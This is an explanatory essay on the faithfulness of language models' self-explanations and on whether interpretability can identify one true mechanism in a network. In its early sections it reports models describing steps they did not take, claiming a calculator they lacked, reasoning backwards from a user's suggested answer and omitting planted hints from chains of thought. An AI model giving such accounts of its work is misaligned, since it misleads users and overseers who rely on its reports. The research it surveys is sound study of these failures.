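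The best-known example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to give the answer immediately. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the features behind the answer with an attribution graph. They found that the model works along several paths at once. One estimates the answer's approximate size, and another works out the last digit exactly. This is neither recall from a huge memorised table of sums nor the method children learn at school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their paper on the model, describes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

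Neither path gives the answer alone. But suppose the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got 95, Claude replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and went on to the tens. The researchers didn't find these steps in the model. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post about a physicist's video on the research, quotes the reply and concludes in its title that Claude "lacks self-awareness", but one sum is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

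The reply fully justifies believing that 36 + 59 is 95, since anyone who doubts the answer can follow the steps and confirm it. It fails only Davidson's test, because those steps didn't produce the answer.

Training helps explain why a model can get a sum right but describe its own method wrongly. Training text contains many sums without working, and to predict the number after the equals sign, the model has to produce it in one go, by whatever method its weights can support. The text also contains many worked examples, and to predict those, the model has to learn how people describe addition. Nothing in this training rewards the model for describing its own method accurately. Since people don't add the way the model does, it also has few if any descriptions of its actual method to learn from.

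People are in a similar position more often than they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

There are two reasons to be careful with the Claude example. Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, so the model may do some carrying that they miss. The question "how did you get 95?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks it may want to hear how to add such numbers, and Claude's reply explains that correctly.

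### Hints that go unmentioned

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is sometimes a more reliable guide to how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation of the square root of 0.64, it really did compute the square root of 64 along the way.

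They then gave the model a problem that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out without a tool. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. In another, the user mentioned having got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's supposed calculation changed to match. In the square root problem, suggesting a wrong answer did not change the result. The written steps looked equally plausible in both problems, and the researchers needed an experiment to tell them apart.

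Miles Turpin and colleagues had shown in 2023 how common this could be, without looking inside the models. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), and the models became more likely to answer (A) to a new question. In a separate test without worked examples, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In both tests, the models' written reasoning gave other grounds for the favoured answer and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

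These experiments are good evidence that the explanations left out a cause, because the researchers planted the cause themselves. But they work only when the planted hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. When a model ignores hints, researchers can't use them to test whether its explanations leave out causes, and those explanations may be no better than before.

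### Guessing what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues therefore looked for what explanations get right. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model answers whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, receives the case and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer for a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

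They score explanations by how much of the possible improvement they deliver:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%.

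This gain alone isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because any sensible argument for the same answer might help. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3 percentage points for the other families. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about their own workings that an outsider can't get by watching their answers. The difference is consistent, even when the outsider is the stronger model, but explanations from other models still gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The explanations seem to help prediction mostly because they are reasonable arguments, and models tend to act on reasonable arguments.

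The explanations can also mislead. About 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the men and women changed places. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Moral dilemmas had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

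A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of its unpredictability doesn't come from poor explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a perfect predictor could do despite this variation. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78%, and the model's explanations achieved 36%.

### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training never rewards accurate self-description, researchers can add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own computations, using interpretability experiments to produce the correct answers. Some questions were about activation patching, the same operation as an interchange intervention. For example, the model had to predict whether its completion of "Paris is the capital of" would change, and to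 what, if researchers overwrote some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". Other questions were about hints, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change if the words "Hint: B" were removed from the prompt.

They put these questions about Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to three explainers: the original Qwen3-8B, a copy they had trained to explain, and a model from another family that they had trained in the same way. The figures are the percentage of completely correct answers.

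| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |

The untrained model hardly ever expected a hint to matter. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, when the answer actually changed in about half the cases. (Li and colleagues add that, according to Chen and colleagues, no model without such training ever reports using a hint. That overstates the earlier result, in which models did so in a sizeable minority of cases.)

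Training helps, and it helps more when the model describes itself than when it describes another model. But the model may get this advantage without examining its own workings. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what Qwen3-8B would say without the hint by answering the question without the hint. Llama can't do this as well, because its own answer may differ. Similarly, a woman can predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant from what she would like herself, without knowing how either of them decides.

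In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what the features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B did better than a much larger model from its own family, but two closely related models of the same size did about as well, at least on one of the two measures. Models seem to do better at this task when their activations are similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-8B itself is only the extreme case of that similarity.

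Another problem is that training a model to describe its behaviour may change that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for drifting from it. The behaviour still drifted a little. One would expect the model's explanations to be out of date, since every example it learned from described the original behaviour.

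The explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. When the two called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time in a test with hints, 82% when judging people's stories about their own conduct, and 63% when explaining when it would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the effect disappeared. It remained when Guo and colleagues replaced all the training explanations with ones that described Llama, although the two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53% of cases. The researchers also taught the model answers, but no explanations, to invented questions in an alien vocabulary, and it still correctly described how a hint affected its answers 90.5% of the time.

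They also examined the model's internal activations, using pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question's run into the other's and measured, for every layer and token, how far this shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

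This is the best evidence so far that a model's account of its behaviour can depend on the same activations as the behaviour. The same result would also appear if the model explained itself by internally answering the question again, since that would use the same parts. In either case, the explanations in this study concern which answer the model would give and don't describe how it reaches that answer.

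### What a model is able to report

Barez and colleagues review the evidence on privileged access and list several failures. In one study, models were no better at judging their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at judging another model's. In another, AI agents tried to predict how models would behave in changed situations, and tools that read the models' activations helped them no more than transcripts of what the models had written. A third study showed that a program with no access to a model's activations could pass the standard tests for putting those activations into words. High scores on those tests may therefore show only that a system is good at guessing.

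Some evidence does support privileged access. Researchers have inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything. The model sometimes named the concept, though it had not been trained for the task. This is hard to explain as guessing, because the concept did not appear in the text. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliable.

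One would expect a patchy result if models can report some of their internal states and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, tries to find which states they can report. The researchers look for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They calculate how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average the effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to say the word from anything peculiar to one sentence. The result is a table of numbers for each layer, which they call the Jacobian lens. Applying it to the activations at any point gives a ranked list of words the model is ready to say.

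For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that were in neither the request nor the reply. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complicated reasoning. Most of the model's features were not among these representations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this division to the way people can describe a plan they are making but not how they keep their balance.

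If this is right, it may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't describe how it adds. Looking up the last digit of 6 + 9 is routine processing, so it probably uses features the model can't report. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and methods. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that their lens is approximate. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

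One of their experiments bears on Davidson's condition. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but didn't train it to behave differently when nobody interrupted. Its behaviour still improved, and words like "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so the reasons the model was ready to give had become a cause of its behaviour.

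In an example of Anscombe's, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective has. People usually treat a model's self-explanation like the detective's notes and try to correct it when it is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues treated it more like the shopping list and changed the behaviour. Li and colleagues also suggest training models to act as their explanations describe. This would make the explanations true, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to know why an existing model gave a particular answer.

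### Plausible, predictive and true

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that most tests of self-explanations show much. A common test removes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. But a model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or because it ran a second time. It may also keep its answer when the evidence is gone. For example, some models still report whether a review is positive after every opinion word has been deleted. Asking for an explanation can also alter the answer.

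These criticisms are fair, and the newer studies address some of them. Mayne and colleagues used real cases instead of mutilated text, and estimated the effect of repeated runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues go too far when they claim that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. When a model explains an answer it has just given, the activations from producing that answer are normally still available to it, though experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them.

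They also point out that people find these explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. They recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument. For example, a doctor could ask a model for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide for herself. This is sensible, and it works for the sum because the argument about carrying the one is sound whoever makes it. But it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the model relied on, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

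Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three properties an explanation may have. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, predictive if it helps them anticipate the model's other answers, and true of the mechanism if the model carried out the steps the explanation describes.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Predictive? | True of the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the one | Yes | Yes, for sums it gets right | Apparently not |
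| Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum and looked up the last digit | Not to most people | Yes | Yes, as far as the tools show |
| GPT-5.2 avoids taking active measures | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| The four-pixel network compares pixel 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 | Yes | Yes, for pixels of 0 and 1 | No |

Readers' ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, and Mayne and colleagues' gain measures prediction, but neither can show that the explanation describes the mechanism correctly. Claude's explanation that it carries the one would score very well on both, because any two correct methods of addition give the same answer to every sum.

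To distinguish the two methods, a researcher could run the model on 36 + 59 and replace only the activations that represent the answer's last digit with those from 36 + 51, where that digit is 7. If the model adds as its explanation describes, the ones column now comes to 7 with nothing to carry, the tens column is 3 + 5, and the answer should be 87. If it combines a last digit with an estimate, and the estimate still lies between 88 and 97, the answer should be 97.

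Someone who believes Claude's explanation could reply that the swap replaced the digit but left the old carry elsewhere in the model, which would also give 97. Researchers can test this too, because removing the carry from that place should turn 95 into 85. If a thorough search finds no such place, the explanation is probably false.

Even a model that passed might have been reciting the textbook explanation, which is true of any model that happens to use the textbook method. To test for this, researchers could train two copies of a model to add equally well by different methods, use swaps to confirm that the methods differ, and ask each copy how it got its answer. Neither copy should see any text that describes its method. If both say they carried the one, the claim fits both copies' answers and is true of one copy, but it isn't evidence of how either copy adds. If each copy describes its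 own method, and moving the activations for one method into the other copy changes both how that copy adds and how it says it adds, then the copies are reporting their methods.

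## Whether a network has one correct mechanism

Comparing two copies of a model that add differently makes sense only if each copy has one method of adding and experiments can identify it. Anyone who explains an output by the mechanism that produced it assumes something similar. But suppose two researchers give different accounts of how the same network adds, and both accounts pass every test. If the accounts can't both be true, it is unclear which one explains the network's answer.

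The serious difficulty arises when several incompatible accounts fit one network. A milder problem, easily confused with this one, is that two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which method each network uses, but each may still have a single mechanism.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, illustrates the milder problem. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that small networks can do this kind of addition by using trigonometry to turn it into rotation around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method Clock and found that some very similar networks use another method, which it calls Pizza. The clock in that paper had 59 hours, but the example here uses the usual 12 because they are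 easier to follow.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle of radius 1, with 30 degrees between neighbours. If we measure anticlockwise from the right, 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5).

Clock adds the angles. The sum of 270 and 150 is 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and the number at 60 degrees is 2. The network holds coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

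first coordinate = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

second coordinate = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 2. The calculation multiplies numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which a network can do with attention.

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers, here (−0.43, −0.25). Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same straight line through the centre, whether the pair is 9 and 5, 6 and 8, or 1 and 1. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, because absolute values are enough, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. In a simplified version that Zhong and colleagues describe, the network calculates two numbers from the midpoint (x, y):

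|x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|) ÷ √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) ÷ 1.41 = 0.35

The point with these coordinates lies in the direction of about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2, at 60.

Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 8 is 10 and 3 + 9 is 0, but the midpoint of both pairs is the centre. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When the researchers left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91%, and with all six it got 100%.

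Both methods can give perfect answers, so the researchers measured how strongly the networks favoured the correct answer. With Pizza, the score for that answer should fall as the two inputs get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre, whereas with Clock the distance shouldn't matter. On a scale from 0 (distance fully determines the score) to 1 (distance is irrelevant), the result was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for another. The first had a simplified design with no working attention, which makes multiplication harder. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the amount of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

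Researchers can't assume that two networks that give the same answers work the same way, but experiments can show whether they do. Zhong and colleagues think that some networks mix the two methods, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Of the one-layer networks that got every answer right, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out in detail what the others did.

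### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the more serious problem in a network even smaller than the four-pixel one. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It learned to compute XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network is so small that the researchers could try every possible circuit and count how many accounts met the field's usual standards.

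They searched in two ways. In one, which they call "where-then-what", they ran every circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are 1", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 complete readings, for a total of more than 45,000 accounts of one network.

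In the other approach, "what-then-where", the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted the network, with a total of 159 placements for which every interchange intervention had the predicted effect.

A rough summary and a detailed one can both be true, so Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, yet describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the accounts they found are incompatible in this sense.

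As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the typical number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way of placing an algorithm, and none had only one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to four gates.

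The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and two of them agree about every hidden neuron. In both, one neuron in the last hidden layer represents "the inputs match" and another represents "the inputs aren't both 1". The output neuron computes "the inputs don't match" in one reading and "the inputs don't match and aren't both 1" in the other. These are equivalent for all inputs, because inputs that are both 1 match. But a researcher could set both hidden neurons to "false", a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, and check the output. The search for readings used only ordinary runs, so it couldn't distinguish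 the two.

Some of the accounts in the second approach also look like the same account in different words. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs aren't both 1", then checks that both statements are true. Another computes "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then checks that both statements are false. In the listed network, the two algorithms fit the same pairs of neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means yes or no.

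But other differences are real. In that network, the step "at least one input is 1" fits either of two neurons equally well in the swap tests, so someone who wants to change how the network uses this step can't tell from the tests which neuron to alter. So the problem remains even if the true number of rival accounts is far below 45,000.

### Rocks, walls and untrained networks

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988. He argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from a thing's physical states to a computer's states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, spending a minute in each. A rock lying in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we call its first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the program's states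 in the right order. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern among its molecules must have the right structure.

These are called triviality arguments because they imply that the claim that something implements a computation is true but worthless. The usual reply is that the rock must also do what the program would have done in other circumstances. If pressing a key would have sent the program to a third state, some action on the rock must have the corresponding effect. David Chalmers added that the program's states should have parts, each corresponding to a part of the physical system. Causal abstraction, which tests a simple model against the effects of interventions, includes both requirements, so it should rule out the rock.

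Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these demands aren't enough if researchers may redescribe a network's activations in any way they like. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with digital images or pieces of text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
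- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly, because the activations can always be reversibly redescribed so that every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts.

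The rough reason is that if no layer loses information, the activations still determine the input. The redescription can therefore recover the input and calculate any values the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the required output, because the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In effect, the redescription carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the input and produce the output.

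The theorem doesn't apply to the four-pixel network because the network breaks the second assumption. Its hidden activations are all 0 whenever both pairs match, so no redescription of them could fit the rival rule that compares the first pixel with the third. Language models may satisfy the assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly loses no information, at least if it calculates with perfect precision.

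The researchers also tested how easy it is to find such redescriptions in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public weights. The task was to complete a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, with the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate step was to note the order in which the names appear. To find a redescription, they trained a second, reversible network to make the swaps succeed. It reached 100% accuracy on new swaps, even in untrained models with random weights.

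The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they can't perform the task, so this result is separate evidence. It is also the more worrying result, because a model with random weights has learned no method for handling names. Comparing outputs on an ordinary run would expose the mistake, since the algorithm predicts the right name and an untrained model doesn't reliably give it. But that check wouldn't catch the same mistake in a trained model that gets the names right by some other method.

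The theorem guarantees only that a suitable redescription exists, and finding it isn't always possible in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, one algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Even with elaborate redescriptions, this algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues think their second network was too small to find a better redescription.

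### Allowing only simple redescriptions

The obvious response is to allow only simple redescriptions, usually linear ones such as rotations. The next layer of a network can easily use information in this form, so the network is more likely to actually use it.

An imaginary machine from Geiger and colleagues shows what such a limit excludes. It takes four pixels and computes two results: whether the first pair matches, and a final verdict of "alike" or "not alike", which it works out from all four pixels in one step. It never compares the last two pixels separately. But you can infer from the two results whether the last pair matches, so under a loose enough redescription the machine does implement the rule with two comparisons. To set the first comparison to "same", a researcher would then have to overwrite a value and also rewire the step that produces the verdict so that it depends only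 on the last two pixels. A linear limit would exclude this redescription because it isn't linear.

The Pythia results support this limit. With linear redescriptions, the version with 410 million weights came close to passing the swap tests only at the end of training, when it could also do the task. As training went on, simpler redescriptions were enough, which suggests training gradually made the information more accessible.

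However, a linear limit would miss real exceptions, such as the network with onion-like layers, while without any limit every mechanism would qualify. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They point out that researchers had a similar argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

The linear limit also wouldn't rule out any of the 159 placements in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm directly to neurons or sets of neurons, without any rotation. Allowing rotations could only add more placements.

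### Testing accounts on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any redescription, because even a strange one lets researchers control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they don't think every implementation gives a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tried yet, or after it has learned more, and rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers.

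For example, suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, the account was wrong or too general. An artificial redescription fitted to shapes and faces doesn't predict how she will do with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers found an algorithm's steps inside language models using only linear redescriptions. Finding those steps helped predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task.

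This seems the right standard for most questions about large models, and it probably excludes many redescriptions like those Sutter and colleagues found. It is less useful for XOR, because the network answers all four possible inputs correctly and every account matches those answers, which leaves no new inputs to test. Someone could feed the network values such as 0.4 and check which interpretations of its neurons still hold, but the task doesn't define a right answer for such inputs. The standard might help more with the handwritten digits, because the 3,209 circuits worked on the training images and some might fail on new ones.

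### Accepting several accounts

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one correct division into parts, so they would not expect a single correct account of it. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism. The group points out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level.

Pluralism is convincing when accounts differ in level of detail. Accounts of the four-pixel network in terms of pairs and in terms of weights can both be true. But pluralism doesn't remove the conflict in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the level of detail the same. If two researchers disagree about which neuron performs a step, they can't settle the matter by saying that they have different interests.

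A pragmatist could go further and accept any account that lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously. They describe a dispute over whether one search method misrepresents networks by activating pathways that are normally dormant. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that it still allows prediction and control. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but not for someone asking why the network gave its answer on an ordinary run, because a pathway that was dormant during that run didn't produce the answer.

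### What would settle the matter

Stricter tests would resolve some of the disagreement. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. To catch similar errors in research on neural networks, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend repeating every analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If an account fits the random copy just as well, the fit is no evidence that the trained network works that way. They admit that this test is very easy to pass. It exposes accounts that would fit anything, but can't choose between two accounts that fit only the trained network.

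Researchers can test two accounts of a network's mechanism against each other by carrying out an intervention for which the accounts predict different results, and seeing which is wrong. If the accounts predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment on the network can separate them. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. In such a case it may not matter which account researchers give, since both give the same answer to every what-if question.

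Most existing accounts aren't complete enough for such a test, because they cover only a few neurons and make no predictions about the rest. Researchers could start with the XOR networks. They could merge the accounts that differ only in wording, then require each remaining one to predict the effect of every intervention they try on the six hidden neurons, including combinations that never occur in ordinary runs. If an account leaves out a neuron, they would have to show that the neuron makes no difference.

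If only one account survived, the network would have had a single mechanism that the earlier tests were too weak to find. If several survived and made the same predictions, researchers could choose between them for convenience. It is quite possible that none would survive, because even six neurons may not behave exactly like logic gates. All 45,000 accounts would then be approximations, and researchers would have to decide how much error to accept before asking which one is correct.

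## Whether an account of a large model can be both short and true

The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched has only six hidden neurons, so researchers can at least list everything an account of it leaves out. They can't do this for a model with billions of weights, because any account a person can follow has to omit nearly all of its weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for mechanisms will fail for this reason.

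### A terabyte and a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the weights into an explanation about a billion times smaller. If someone could, they add, engineers might use it to build a much smaller model that does the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

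Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to the weather. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, because in a system with enough weakly connected parts, the useful patterns appear only at a larger scale. They recommend starting from those larger patterns.

Their most practical worry is that a summary leaves out edge cases first, although these are often the dangerous ones. Much of a model's complexity deals with such cases, which no simple rule gets right.

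They support this with several disappointing results. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of a language model called BERT, but the pattern did not hold in a different collection of text. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handle one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company's researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into features, after a simple baseline detected harmful intent in users' messages better than the autoencoders did.

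The argument about file size is stronger against an account of a whole model than against an account of one answer. A telephone directory can't be summarized briefly, but one line can explain how somebody found a particular number in it. Hinton's remark is limited in the same way, because there may be a simple reason why the network found a pedestrian in one photograph even if there is no simple rule for pedestrians in general. However, a model might draw on a million small factors for every answer, in which case even a single answer would have no short explanation. Only experiments can show which possibility is closer to the truth.

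Williams and colleagues reply to the comparison with the weather, naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. They argue that the field is not reductionist, because a mechanism can have parts of any size. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism in the brain, and is itself explained by a smaller mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other. This answers the charge of reductionism well, and the two sides are closer than they sound, since Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study patterns of activity across many neurons. But the reply doesn't address the edge cases, because an account in terms of large parts also has to leave things out.

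### The exceptions to a one-line rule

The four-pixel network shows how a short account can go wrong. Its rule gives the wrong label for about one image in 1,300. This happens when neither pair of pixels matches but one pair's gap is more than 199 times the other's.

For example, the pixels (0, 255, 10, 11) have gaps of 255 and 1. The total is 254 − 0.99 × 256, or 0.56, so the network outputs "not alike". The full trace gives this label without marking the image as unusual, while the rule alone gives the wrong label, also without any warning. A test of the rule on 100 random images would find no mistake about 93% of the time.

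This example shows the edge-case worry on a small scale, but it also contains part of an answer. All of the more than three million exceptions follow one pattern, so a single extra clause covers them. For accounts of large models, whether the exceptions are this orderly probably matters more than how many there are.

### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are the most developed attempt so far to give a short account of a single answer from a large language model. Researchers at Anthropic described them two months before Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments, which doesn't include them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make an attribution graph.

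A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs made of features. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises the substitute for differing from the real MLPs and for having many active features. Giving the second penalty more weight leaves fewer active features but makes the substitute a worse copy, so researchers already give up some accuracy for brevity at this stage.

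The largest substitute built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token, and its average error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues built a substitute with 88 active features and an error of 11.5%. They ran the smaller model with this substitute in place of its MLPs. On prompts where the original model had been right but not very confident, the modified model chose the same next token half the time.

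A copy that is wrong half the time isn't a good basis for explaining answers, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. Wherever the features' output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference as a fixed amount, called an error node. If the real output is 7.3 and the features supply 6.1, the error node supplies 1.2. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the model, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

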